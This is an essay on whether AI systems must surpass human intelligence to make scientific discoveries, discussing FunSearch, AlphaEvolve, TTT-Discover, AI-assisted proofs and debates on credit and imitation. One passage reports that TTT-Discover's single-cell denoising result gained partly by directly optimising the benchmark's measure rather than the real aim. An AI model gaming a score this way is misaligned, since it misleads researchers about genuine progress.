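# Must an AI system exceed human intelligence to make novel scientific discoveries?

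## What counts as a discovery, and what would it mean to exceed human intelligence?

AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters disagree about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system must be more intelligent than people to make scientific discoveries. In *Questions about the Future of AI* (April 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models, which had memorised almost every known fact about the world, had apparently not made any new discoveries. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew so much would notice when two facts together imply a third. *Dwarkesh's Question*, a February 2025 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, quotes his medical example, in which someone who had memorised that much medicine would see that two things cause the same symptom and spot a cure. Lack of use could hardly be the reason, because tens of millions of people had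 used such models seriously, as the essayist Gwern observed in *AI Daydreaming*.

The situation has since changed. In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI systems had connected ideas across mathematics and settled hundreds of important open problems. The same month, Avigad (2026) recalled in *The Future of Mathematics* that as late as January he had told audiences that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics.

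Patel saw two ways to interpret the original puzzle. A sceptic could infer that systems with such vast knowledge and no discoveries were not generally intelligent. An enthusiast could infer that once systems became generally intelligent, their knowledge would put them far ahead of people. Both inferences tie discovery to general intelligence, and the results of 2026 call that link into question. To judge whether the link holds, we need to know what these systems are, what a discovery is, and whom a system has to beat to "exceed human intelligence".

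### Language models and their training

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. It writes an answer by predicting a piece, adding it to the text, and repeating. The predictions depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers, which developers tune in stages.

In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of mostly human writing. At each point, they compare its prediction with the piece of text that came next and adjust the model's numbers slightly to make that piece more probable. Patel likened the result to a person skimming every textbook ever written. Pretraining gives the model the wide knowledge that made the lack of discoveries look so odd.

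Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards comes later. Developers give the model problems whose answers a machine can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a program that must pass tests. The model produces many attempts, and further training makes it more likely to take the kinds of steps that led to accepted attempts. This can work even when no human text contains the solution.

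The checking procedure, or verifier, can be anything that distinguishes good candidates from bad ones. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, is a strict verifier. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, considers this far more stringent than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove. Elsewhere the verifier may be a score on a test set, or a laboratory experiment that takes weeks. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, argue that AI now generates hypotheses so quickly that, without reliable checking on the same scale, it could hinder science.

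### New to whom, and checked by whom

A workable definition of a discovery is a result that is new to public knowledge and that someone has checked well enough for others to rely on.

A pupil who works out Pythagoras' theorem unaided has found something new to the pupil but not to mathematics. It can be hard to tell whether a language model's result is new to its field, because developers train these models on so much text that the result may already be in some overlooked paper. Patel recalls that when AI systems began to solve open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, people suspected that nobody had seriously tried those problems or that a similar solution was already in print.

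Biologists had a sharper dispute in September 2026, after Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a first discovery from its new molecular biology laboratory. There, 950 Claude agents (copies of the model that work through a task on their own) had searched for 21 hours. According to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), the agents flagged a repeating pattern in the DNA around a known enzyme, and Anthropic said nobody had catalogued it. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his team had already discovered the pattern. The agents' finding was still new to public knowledge unless his team had published it. Another biologist objected that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the discovery lies in working out what the cluster does, which would make the agents' finding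 a promising lead rather than a discovery.

Finding a result and recognising its value can also happen separately, as a recent case in mathematics shows. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof came as some 17 million lines of code with no explanatory paper, and that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. The proof is therefore new, and others can rely on it. Yet AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute called the proof historic but withheld its $1 million prize, because its rules require mathematicians to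 understand the proof and broadly accept it first.

Grant Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, gives the reasoning behind such a rule. He argues that proofs were always a stand-in for mathematicians' true goal, human understanding, and that they become a worse stand-in once machines can generate them without it. He would give a new and compelling explanation the kind of academic credit that used to go to a new proof. That is a good argument about what to reward, but the Riemann proof is no less of a discovery, because others can build on the theorem whether or not anyone yet understands why it holds.

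### Solving a problem, posing one, inventing a concept

Discoveries also differ in how much of the work other people have already done. Mathematicians have stated the Riemann hypothesis exactly and agree that it matters, so only the solution is missing. Posing a new problem means choosing a question worth answering from endless possible ones. Inventing a concept goes further and gives a field new terms to think in, as group theory did for the study of symmetry.

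The vast majority of AI results in 2026 are of the first kind. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that AI systems can "ask powerful questions" or open profound new fields of mathematics. Patel agrees but points out that AI solved a problem on the Clay Institute's prize list without those abilities. Both are right, and together their points show that solving posed problems does not require the ability to pose them. Whether creating new concepts requires something that current systems lack is a separate and much more contested question.

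*We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), a commentary from the research organisation RAND, makes a similar distinction. AI had by then made large computational advances, such as AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The commentary acknowledges that some critics might call such programs souped-up supercomputers. Stronger evidence of understanding would be a conceptual idea that, once explained in words, lets a person say "I get it now" and build on it, as Darwin's readers could with natural selection. This test does not require looking inside the machine, but most working scientists would never pass it.

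### Who gets the credit

Many philosophers hold that a discoverer must have certain mental capacities. Duede and Friedman call this the cognitivist view in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* and examine three of these capacities: competence in the field, awareness of the limits of one's own competence, and general knowledge of the domain. The view fits some familiar cases. In 1974, farmers digging a well in China struck fragments of the Terracotta Army, and it seems natural to say that they stumbled on it rather than discovered it. The palaeontologists who found *Tiktaalik*, a fossil form between fish and land animals, in 2004 did discover it, because they had worked out what was missing from the fossil record and where to look for it.

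Duede and Friedman's counterexample is the pulsar. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a second-year doctoral student, noticed a faint, regular signal on the chart of a new radio telescope. She called it "scruff", could not explain it or judge its importance, and kept collecting data until senior astronomers worked out what it was. It would be absurd to deny that she discovered the pulsar, so discovery cannot require that kind of competence. Duede and Friedman instead explain discovery in terms of epistemic gaps, meaning gaps in what people know. A discoverer either reveals a gap, by finding something that existing theory did not lead anyone to expect, or spans one, by filling a gap that people had already identified.

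Duede and Friedman's main AI example is bin packing, where items of different sizes arrive one at a time and the aim is to fit them into as few fixed-size bins as possible. Two simple rules had long dominated: put each item into the first bin with room, or into the bin where it leaves the least space. Researchers combined a language model trained on computer code with a verifier. The model wrote packing rules as short programs, and the verifier ran them on test items, rejected invalid packings and scored the rest by the number of bins used. High-scoring programs went back to the model as examples to improve on. After roughly a million rounds, the system had found a better rule, which packs tightly but avoids leaving spaces too small to use. No part of the system had general mathematical understanding, but Duede and Friedman credit it with the discovery because it bridged a gap that experts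 knew existed. They don't give a calculator the same credit, because it only speeds up work that people can already do in principle.

The account has a weakness. The farmers also brought something unexpected to light, but Duede and Friedman exclude them because exposing an object by accident does not count as succeeding at revealing a gap. Bell Burnell differs from the farmers because she noticed an irregularity and followed it up, which takes ability, if only a modest amount. Still, the argument shows that no rule about the word "discovery" reserves it for beings with broad intelligence. Whether a system needs broad intelligence in practice to get results is an empirical question that philosophy leaves open.

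Credit may also depend on social standing, because a scientific community may accept discoveries only from members who can answer questions and take responsibility. Duede and Friedman concede that today's AI systems typically lack such standing, and they do not propose Nobel Prizes for them, but they regard the barrier as a historical accident. Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress*, by contrast, argues that science is a uniquely human enterprise and that AlphaFold would have failed without the knowledge of protein structures that people had built up. AlphaFold did depend on that knowledge, but this cannot settle who gets credit, because every human scientist depends on earlier work too.

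Cases where a person and an AI both contribute are harder to judge. Alpöge wrote of finding the Riemann proof "working with Claude". According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. By contrast, *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) describes systems that resolve major open questions autonomously. RAND predicted in June 2025 that experts would go on disagreeing for years, because "novel" and "useful" are vague words and it is hard to reconstruct afterwards how much a model contributed. The RAND commentary points out that correct new facts are easy to produce, since anyone can chain a few known facts together, but it is difficult to find one that the field cares about. The prediction has held up well for biology, but only partly for famous mathematical problems. Mathematicians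 had declared those answers important decades before any machine found them, so only the share of the credit remains in dispute.

### Four ways to exceed human intelligence

RAND also says the debate over whether language models are intelligent has become repetitive, partly because neither side has offered a compelling definition of intelligence. Comparing performance on particular tasks avoids much of that problem, but it leaves open whether the system must outperform an average person, the best specialist at the task, everyone at everything, or a whole research field working together.

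An average person cannot prove theorems about prime numbers, so a system that can do so exceeds the average person at that task, but not necessarily at others. The language model in the bin-packing system wrote computer code, and its developers had not designed it specifically for mathematics. The models of late 2026 can do far more, but Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that they still lack basic learning capabilities and that this makes them less productive. Current AI is typically uneven in this way, far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

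Task superiority means being better than every person at one particular task, whatever the system's other weaknesses. In this sense, the claim that AI must exceed human intelligence to make discoveries is close to true by definition, since anyone who solves an unsolved problem has outdone everyone who tried it. The same holds for every human discoverer, and nobody concludes that Bell Burnell exceeded human intelligence. Solving a problem first also doesn't always mean being better at the task. Sometimes few people had tried the problem, and sometimes a system succeeds by making many attempts, as with the million rounds of bin packing, although a specialist's single attempt might be worth far more than one of the system's.

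Across-the-board superiority means being better than people at every kind of intellectual task. No system has it. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Daniel Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion would yield AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The proofs of 2026 came before any system had such superiority, so it is not necessary for solving posed mathematical problems. Human scientists have also made discoveries, though none has ever been better than everyone at everything.

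No scientist has outmatched an entire field either, with its thousands of people, its instruments and its decades of accumulated effort, so exceeding a field cannot be a general condition of discovery. The comparison is still useful because an AI system need not resemble one person. Developers can run 950 copies of a model at once. In a January 2025 essay on automated firms, Patel argued that AIs, which people can copy, merge and scale, have collective advantages that have nothing to do with raw IQ. A large group of copies might therefore outdo a field at some problem even if no single copy matches the field's best specialist.

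The dispute is over a capability threshold, a level of ability below which a system cannot make a given kind of discovery, however many attempts it gets. For the kinds of discovery people have made, any such threshold is no higher than human ability, but a system may still need some ability that people have. Patel suspected in 2025 that creativity and the ability to learn from little evidence are basically the same thing, and that models made no discoveries because they were poor at it. If every kind of discovery depends on one general ability like that, strength at particular tasks will not make up for the lack of it. If the requirement differs from problem to problem, a system with uneven abilities could find a packing rule or prove a famous theorem and still be unable to develop a new concept.

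## Can trying many ideas and checking them make up for less intelligence?

A system that rarely has a good idea can still make discoveries if it has enough ideas and something reliably picks out the good ones. Systems with no general intelligence made discoveries this way long before language models existed.

### Finding things without general intelligence

Natural selection is the oldest example. Random changes to DNA create new variants of an organism, and survival and reproduction test them. Without anyone supplying a design or a goal, this process has produced eyes, as well as enzymes that turn nitrogen from the air into plant food at soil temperature, which factories need great heat and pressure to do. It took more than three billion years and an enormous number of organisms. Strictly, these are inventions rather than discoveries, because an enzyme enters public knowledge only when a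 biologist describes it.

EQP, a theorem-proving program from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, did add to public knowledge. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins conjectured that three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Under the first two, order and grouping make no difference to "or". The third is n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x, where + means "or" and n means "not". Every Boolean algebra obeys all three, but nobody could prove that everything obeying them is a Boolean algebra. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation*, the logician Alfred Tarski gave the problem to many of his students and colleagues, and it stayed open until EQP proved the conjecture in 1996.

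EQP started from the three equations and the denial of the statement to be proved. It combined equations to derive new ones until it reached a contradiction. McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, reports that the successful search took about eight days and ended on 10 October 1996. Each derived equation follows logically from earlier ones, so checking is part of every step. Because EQP could have bugs, McCune used its proof to guide an older program to a fully detailed proof of the same theorem, which a third, very simple program then checked.

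People contributed a good deal to EQP's success. In the early 1980s Steve Winker had shown by hand that the theorem would follow if there were two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C), so EQP's first proof only had to establish that much weaker condition. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, researchers also ran fourteen searches of several days each with different settings. They added a shortcut that considered only the simplest ways of matching two equations, which in some cases cut millions of possible inferences to tens but could have blocked every route to a proof. Mathematicians have since studied EQP's proofs closely and learned little from them about why the theorem is true.

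The search for the antibiotic halicin relied on a much less certain check. In 2020 Stokes and colleagues measured how well 2,335 molecules stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, and trained a neural network to predict this effect from a molecule's structure. They then applied it to a library of 6,111 compounds, according to *Machine Learning in Antibacterial Drug Design*. The network ranked molecules that chemists had already made and listed, and proposed none of its own. According to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatrics*, the researchers chose candidates by score, chemical structure and availability, and halicin then worked in mice against two dangerous bacteria. *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs* adds that halicin was an existing drug that kills bacteria in a new way, and that a separate screen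 of 107 million compounds found eight more antibacterials. The network's predictions were fallible but cheap, so the researchers used them to choose which molecules to test more reliably, at greater expense, in the laboratory.

AlphaFold is a poor example of trying many ideas and checking them, because it usually needs only a few tries at a protein. People supplied nearly all of its evidence in the form of known protein shapes. In a 2020 contest, organisers checked its predictions against unpublished laboratory results. AlphaFold has task superiority at predicting protein shapes and no ability outside that area. It shows that a narrow system can do without many attempts if its developers have enough examples to train it on.

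### The arithmetic of many attempts

Call the probability that one attempt produces a correct new result the hit rate, p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, N of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A system with a hit rate of one in 1,000 would have about a 95% chance of at least one success in 3,000 attempts. A specialist who succeeds one time in ten would need 29 attempts to reach the same 95%. The system's hit rate is a hundred times lower, so it needs roughly a hundred times as many attempts. It is still cheaper overall if each of its attempts costs less than about a hundredth of the specialist's.

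When the chance p that a single attempt succeeds is small, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds depends almost entirely on p times N. A more intelligent system has a higher p, and a bigger computing budget allows a higher N, so within this range money can replace intelligence. A 95% chance of success takes about 3/p attempts. A system with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt therefore needs about three million attempts, which is too many for a person but feasible for a computer writing short programs.

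Trying many ideas helps only if a check can find the success among thousands of failures. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is right, and a check passes every right candidate but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it passes the right one and about ten wrong ones, so only about 9% of those that pass are right. If the check passes only 0.01% of wrong candidates, about 91% of those that pass are right.

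More attempts do not improve these percentages, because they add right and wrong candidates in the same proportion. The percentages depend on how the check's error rate compares with the hit rate. For the specialist with a hit rate of one in ten, about 92% of the ideas that pass the weaker check are right. For a system with a hit rate of one in a million, about 99% of the ideas that pass even the stricter check are wrong. So a less intelligent system needs both more attempts and a more accurate check. This is a large part of why the method has done best in mathematics and computing, where a check can be close to perfect.

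### FunSearch and a million short programs

Google DeepMind built FunSearch, the bin-packing system that Duede and Friedman credit with a discovery. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) also applies it to the cap set problem. The problem uses a grid of points in n dimensions, where each coordinate can be 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a set of these points with no three in a line, counting lines that wrap around the edges of the grid. Mathematicians want the largest one, and they know its exact size only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions there are around 3^1,600 possibilities, far too many to check one by one.

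The language model writes a short function that gives every point a priority, rather than writing down a cap set itself. The researchers wrote the rest of the program, which starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority point that does not complete a line. Every set it builds is therefore valid, and is scored by its number of points. The system discards functions that crash or take too long.

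A database stores the rest. As with bin packing, good programs go back to the model as examples. Each prompt contains two of them in order of score, followed by the opening line of a third function for the model to complete. The model often makes only a small improvement, but it can build on that improvement in the next prompt. To keep the search from getting stuck on one mediocre idea, the researchers split the database into separate groups. Every four hours the system empties the worse half of the groups and restarts each with the best program from one of the remaining groups.

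With around a million samples from the model, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, more than anyone had found before. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set that large. If each run has a 4 in 140 chance, a team that stopped after ten runs would miss the result about three times out of four. Repeated attempts worked here because the researchers could run the experiment many times and because counting points is a perfect check.

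The model itself contributed modestly. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call it "a source of diverse (syntactically correct) programs with occasionally interesting ideas", and they found that the results did not depend much on which code model they used. Still, its changes were far better than random ones. For decades, researchers had evolved programs by changing them at random, and they had to design the allowed changes by hand for each problem. A model that has learned from human code makes changes that usually yield a working program.

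People also contributed to the discoveries. In a related search for ways to combine small cap sets into large ones, the researchers read one of the best functions FunSearch had found and noticed that it treated certain coordinates symmetrically. They then restricted the search to sets with that symmetry, which raised the best proven lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with the number of dimensions from 2.2180 to 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, but the best upper bound is 2.756.

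### AlphaEvolve and fewer, better attempts

In 2025 Google DeepMind replaced FunSearch with AlphaEvolve, which uses much stronger models (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). A person supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and a function that scores any solution. A language model receives some earlier programs with their scores and writes replacements for specific passages of code. The system applies these changes, runs the new program on easy tests and then on harder ones if it passes, and stores the result. It uses two models, a fast one that produces many suggestions and a slower one that occasionally produces a better suggestion.

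FunSearch changed functions of 10 to 20 lines, but AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines. For many mathematical problems, the program that AlphaEvolve changes is itself a search method. It gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. Methods that make large gains early on are later replaced by methods that are good at fine adjustment.

The researchers tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. For example, it raised the largest known number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere in eleven dimensions from 592 to 593. Its most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. Some methods use even fewer, but they don't work when applied repeatedly to multiply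 larger grids, and a low count is valuable because of that repeated use.

The matrix search also shows why keeping partial successes matters. Its program went through 15 changes. Suppose, for illustration, that each change had a one in ten chance of being right. Getting all 15 right at once would take about 10^15 tries on average, while a system that makes one change at a time and keeps each success would need about 150. Natural selection benefits in the same way, since each small improvement survives and becomes the basis for the next one. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a November 2025 paper on AlphaEvolve, makes this comparison explicitly, with the language model as the source of variation and the scoring function as the measure of fitness.

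FunSearch took millions of samples from its model, while AlphaEvolve typically takes thousands. Part of the reduction comes from better ideas. When Novikov and colleagues used only a small model, or removed the database of earlier programs, the results on the matrix problem got clearly worse. The rest comes from using more computing to evaluate each candidate. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing on one program, while FunSearch needed tests that took at most 20 minutes on one processor. So the comparison does not show exactly how many attempts make up for a given loss of intelligence, but the difference is in the direction the formula predicts.

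A search like this also does not require the strongest models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems and did well for its cost when using models that anyone can download.

Trying many ideas and checking them still requires people who can turn a question into a score. External mathematicians, including Terence Tao, suggested most of AlphaEvolve's open problems and advised on how to set them up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months of effort discovering hidden constraints and working out which scores led the system to valid solutions. People therefore supply some of the intelligence the system lacks when they design the scoring function.

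### TTT-Discover and learning from the attempts

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve improve only their prompts during a search, while their language models stay the same. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, a system that keeps training its model on the problem it is working on.

The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. For each problem, it makes 512 attempts at each of 50 steps, or 25,600 in all, which costs about $500. In each attempt, the model reasons and then writes a program, which scores higher for faster code, a tighter mathematical bound or whatever else the problem calls for. Invalid attempts score zero. The system stores the solutions and starts new attempts from promising ones, and sometimes from ones it has rarely tried.

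After each step the system adjusts the model. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, which suits a model that has to work reliably for many users. A discovery needs only one excellent attempt, and the other 25,599 can score poorly. TTT-Discover therefore weights an attempt with score R in proportion to e^(βR), where a larger β gives the best attempts more influence on the training.

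For comparison, the researchers also gave the unchanged model 25,600 independent attempts and kept the best. This is the closest the literature comes to a direct test of the formula, and the results were mixed compared with the best human results.

| Task | Best human result | Best of 25,600 independent attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem, upper bound (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
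| First autocorrelation inequality, upper bound (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Code for a matrix operation on an H100 chip, in microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Scheduling contest, in millions of points (higher is better) | 847.7 | 772.4 | 848.4 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data, score (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

On the Erdős problem, which asks how evenly one can spread the differences between two sets of whole numbers, independent attempts were enough to beat both the best human result and AlphaEvolve's 0.380924. On the matrix code, 25,600 attempts produced a version about four times slower than the best human entry. A fifth human entrant did better.

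A further experiment on the matrix code tested the two things TTT-Discover adds, training and stored solutions, separately and together. With neither, the best code took 5,352 microseconds. Training alone cut this only to 5,274, while stored solutions alone cut it to 2,061. Both together cut it to 1,203, the only one of the four results to beat the best human. Most of the improvement came from building on earlier successes, and training helped substantially only when there were successes to build on. These are single runs on one task, so the exact times matter less than the size of the gaps.

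TTT-Discover fell short of AlphaEvolve's record on a second autocorrelation inequality, and in another code-writing contest its results were not significantly better than the top human entries. On the fishing-net puzzle in a third contest, it beat the human winner by a tiny margin, but it started from another AI system's program that would already have come fifth. The organisers of the matrix contest judged that its winning approach resembled the best human solutions but was better executed. Most of these results can fairly be called improvements on known approaches. They still surpassed the work of people who had used those approaches, and they came from a model well below the strongest of its time.

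### Sutton's objection to imitation

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for foundational work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2026 talk that generating ideas is only the beginning of discovery. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he says discovery requires producing different options (variation), testing them (evaluation), and keeping and reusing those that work (selective retention). Sutton sees the same process in evolution, the scientific method and reinforcement learning.

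Sutton thinks the main weakness of ordinary generative AI is that it lacks evaluation. A model that learns to imitate human text produces good output when it stays close to its sources, but when it goes beyond them, it cannot tell good new ideas from bad ones. Sutton illustrates this with an old joke about a paper that is both novel and good, except that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. A model may even produce something valuable, but it is lost because nobody recognises its value.

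The arithmetic supports his argument. If one in 1,000 of a generator's ideas is right and it has no verifier, its user gets 999 wrong ideas for every right one. The user then has to check them, which may be most of the work on a hard scientific question. The argument could also explain Patel's puzzle from 2025, since language models may have produced new and correct ideas that nobody checked.

The joke is wrong, though, if it means that nothing in an imitator's output is both new and good. FunSearch's model had learned by imitating human code, yet some of its million samples led, in small steps, to a larger cap set than any mathematician had found. Such samples were rare, and the scoring function and the database picked them out. Sutton would not dispute this. The Decoder reports that he credits systems with an evaluation loop, including AlphaFold and the coding assistant Claude Code, with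 "true creativity and true discovery". He is criticizing generators without an evaluation loop, and almost none of the debated AI discoveries came from such a generator.

Sutton's deeper disagreement is with building on imitation at all. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Patel gave the main reply, which is that learning from human text gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right. In terms of the formula, imitation raises the hit rate above zero, which gives training from experience some successes to reinforce. Sutton rejected this. He said that prior knowledge must be a first guess at some truth, and that a system that only predicts text has no goal and no feedback from the world that would make one answer right and another wrong. He also expects methods that rely on human knowledge to eventually lose to methods that learn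 from experience alone, as he thinks has happened throughout the history of AI.

Sutton may be right about which method will win in the long run, but his reply does not fit the evidence if it means that imitation cannot be a useful start. Once a verifier is attached, there is a right answer, and a model that began as an imitator can supply first guesses at it. TTT-Discover does what Patel described, starting with a language model and improving it with experience collected on one problem. Sutton conceded in the interview that mathematics is different, because a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He thinks the empirical world is harder because a system has to learn what its actions lead to there.

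Training with a verifier can make a model likely to find answers that it would otherwise almost never give. One objection is that this adds no new variation, because rewards only make a model more likely to give answers it could already have given. That may be true in principle, since a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, but it matters little in practice. A model is very unlikely to give an answer with a probability of one in a trillion in any ordinary number of attempts. If training raises that probability to one in 1,000, the model will probably find the answer within a few thousand attempts. In TTT-Discover, the unchanged model did not come near the final matrix code in 25,600 attempts, but after some rounds of keeping the best attempts and learning from them, it was writing code of that quality. Whether skills trained with a verifier also carry over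 to problems without one is a separate question.

### Where more attempts stop helping

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts by one model never quite are, because the same training gives them the same habits and blind spots. Suppose that 3,000 attempts amount to 100 different ideas, each repeated 30 times. With a hit rate of one in 1,000 per idea, the chance of success falls from 95% to about 10%. The designers of these systems therefore work hard to keep attempts varied. FunSearch uses separate groups, AlphaEvolve uses several scores at once, and TTT-Discover returns to neglected solutions. Novikov and colleagues found that asking for good performance on several measures often improved the one measure they cared about, perhaps because the prompts then contained more varied programs.

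Attempts can also build on each other, as the stored programs show, but only if partial progress earns a better score. A cap set with 500 points scores higher than one with 480, but most wrong proofs can't be ranked this way. Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave this as the reason that proving theorems lay outside FunSearch's scope, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues limit their method to problems with a graded score. AI systems have since proved famous theorems, so there are other ways past this obstacle, but they require a higher success rate from the start because no score shows whether the search is getting closer to a proof.

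If the hit rate is zero, no number of attempts will help, but a long run of failures doesn't establish that it is zero. A system with a hit rate of one in 10,000 will fail 3,000 times in a row about 74% of the time, so 3,000 failures wouldn't show that the rate is zero. Someone deciding whether to pay for another 30,000 attempts has to judge the problem on other grounds.

A verifier can also accurately measure the wrong thing. TTT-Discover's method for removing noise from single-cell data beat the standard method on the benchmark, but part of the gain came from steps that directly optimised the benchmark's measure. Eric Sun, an MIT biologist who reviewed the result, warned that better scores on such measures may not lead to new biological insight. The more candidates a system tries, the more likely it is to find one that scores well without achieving the real aim, so a score that is good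 enough for judging ten human proposals may be too loose for 25,600 machine-generated ones.

Finally, many fields have no quick way to check ideas. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator, which rules out most questions that require physical experiments. If a laboratory needs a week to test each idea and tests them one at a time, 3,000 attempts will take 58 years. Researchers can run tests in parallel, or they can use a fast predictor to choose which candidates to test, as Stokes and colleagues did with halicin. A more accurate predictor reduces the number of tests they need, but improving it takes either more data or more intelligence.

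## Can a model trained on human writing reach conclusions that no writer reached?

FunSearch and TTT-Discover found new results by searching with a language model and checking its output, which leaves open whether training on human text can by itself lead a model to anything new. Pretraining adjusts a model only to better predict what people wrote, so one might expect the model to do no better than those people. If no doctor has ever described the cure for a disease, a perfect imitator of medical writing would not describe it either. Sutton's complaint about generators that only imitate starts from the same idea.

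A model trained on human writing is not necessarily limited to conclusions that writers have reached, for three reasons. Predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. The errors of many writers can cancel out. Facts in separate texts can together imply a conclusion that none of their writers drew. The third reason matters most for discovery.

### Why predicting text can be harder than writing it

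In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that a model can need more intelligence than the people whose text it predicts. He asked readers to imagine a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. An author could write one line by picking 89 and 97, multiplying them, and putting down "8,633, 89, 97". A language model reads the line from left to right, so it has to factor 8,633 to predict 89. Predicting the page is much harder than writing it, because multiplying stays easy as the numbers grow, while factoring becomes so hard that nobody can do it in practice for large enough primes.

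Yudkowsky argued that training keeps rewarding a language model for improving even after it matches the writer's ability. If a page lists large numbers with their prime factors, for example, a model that gets better at factoring also gets better at predicting the page, however bad the page's author was at factoring. He did not expect language models to learn to factor large numbers, but the same reasoning applies to scientific papers. A model predicting the report of an experiment has to guess the outcome, which the writer already knew. A model that guessed well would understand the subject better than the experimenters did when they began.

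Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that training on human text does not cap a model at the human level, but he rejected the reasoning. He argued that the difficulty of a task reveals little about what a system will learn from attempting it. Human brains also spend part of their effort trying to predict what the senses will report. Without limits on resources, that task is as hard as predicting the internet, because what people see includes the readings of particle detectors, and predicting those perfectly would take a complete understanding of physics. Yet people do not end up with that understanding. Similarly, trying to predict lottery numbers does not show how clever a person is.

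Kulveit argues that brains and models both have limited resources and use them where they improve prediction most. A model may need few resources to copy the habit of thought behind a common mistake, but far too many to justify learning factoring for the sake of a few odd web pages. How far a model gets depends on its design, data and computing power. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to refute the claim that a system trained to imitate text cannot become smarter than the text, and Kulveit agreed that this claim is false.

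Kulveit's correction matters for discovery because the argument about prime factors shows only that the training task doesn't limit a model to the ability of the people who wrote its training text. We need experiments to learn whether any model has surpassed them, and by how much.

### When the errors of many writers cancel out

Suppose three advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 43.2%, where we multiply by 3 because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is right in both cases, so it is right 64.8% of the time, more often than any one adviser. A majority of 25 such advisers is right about 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

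A language model trained on what many advisers wrote can take a vote of this kind, depending on a setting called the temperature, which controls how the model chooses its answer. If 60% of the texts give the right answer, a well-trained model gives that answer a probability of about 60%. At a temperature of 1, the model picks answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, so it is right about 60% of the time, like a single adviser. Near a temperature of 0, it almost always picks the most probable answer, which amounts to a majority vote.

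Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Transcendence*. They call a model transcendent if its average score on a task is higher than that of the best expert who produced its training data. In their setting, every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question, so a model that fits the data perfectly reproduces the average of the experts' behaviour. At a temperature of 1, its score is therefore the average of their scores, which cannot be higher than the best expert's. At a low temperature, the model can beat the best expert if the most common answer is better than that expert's answers.

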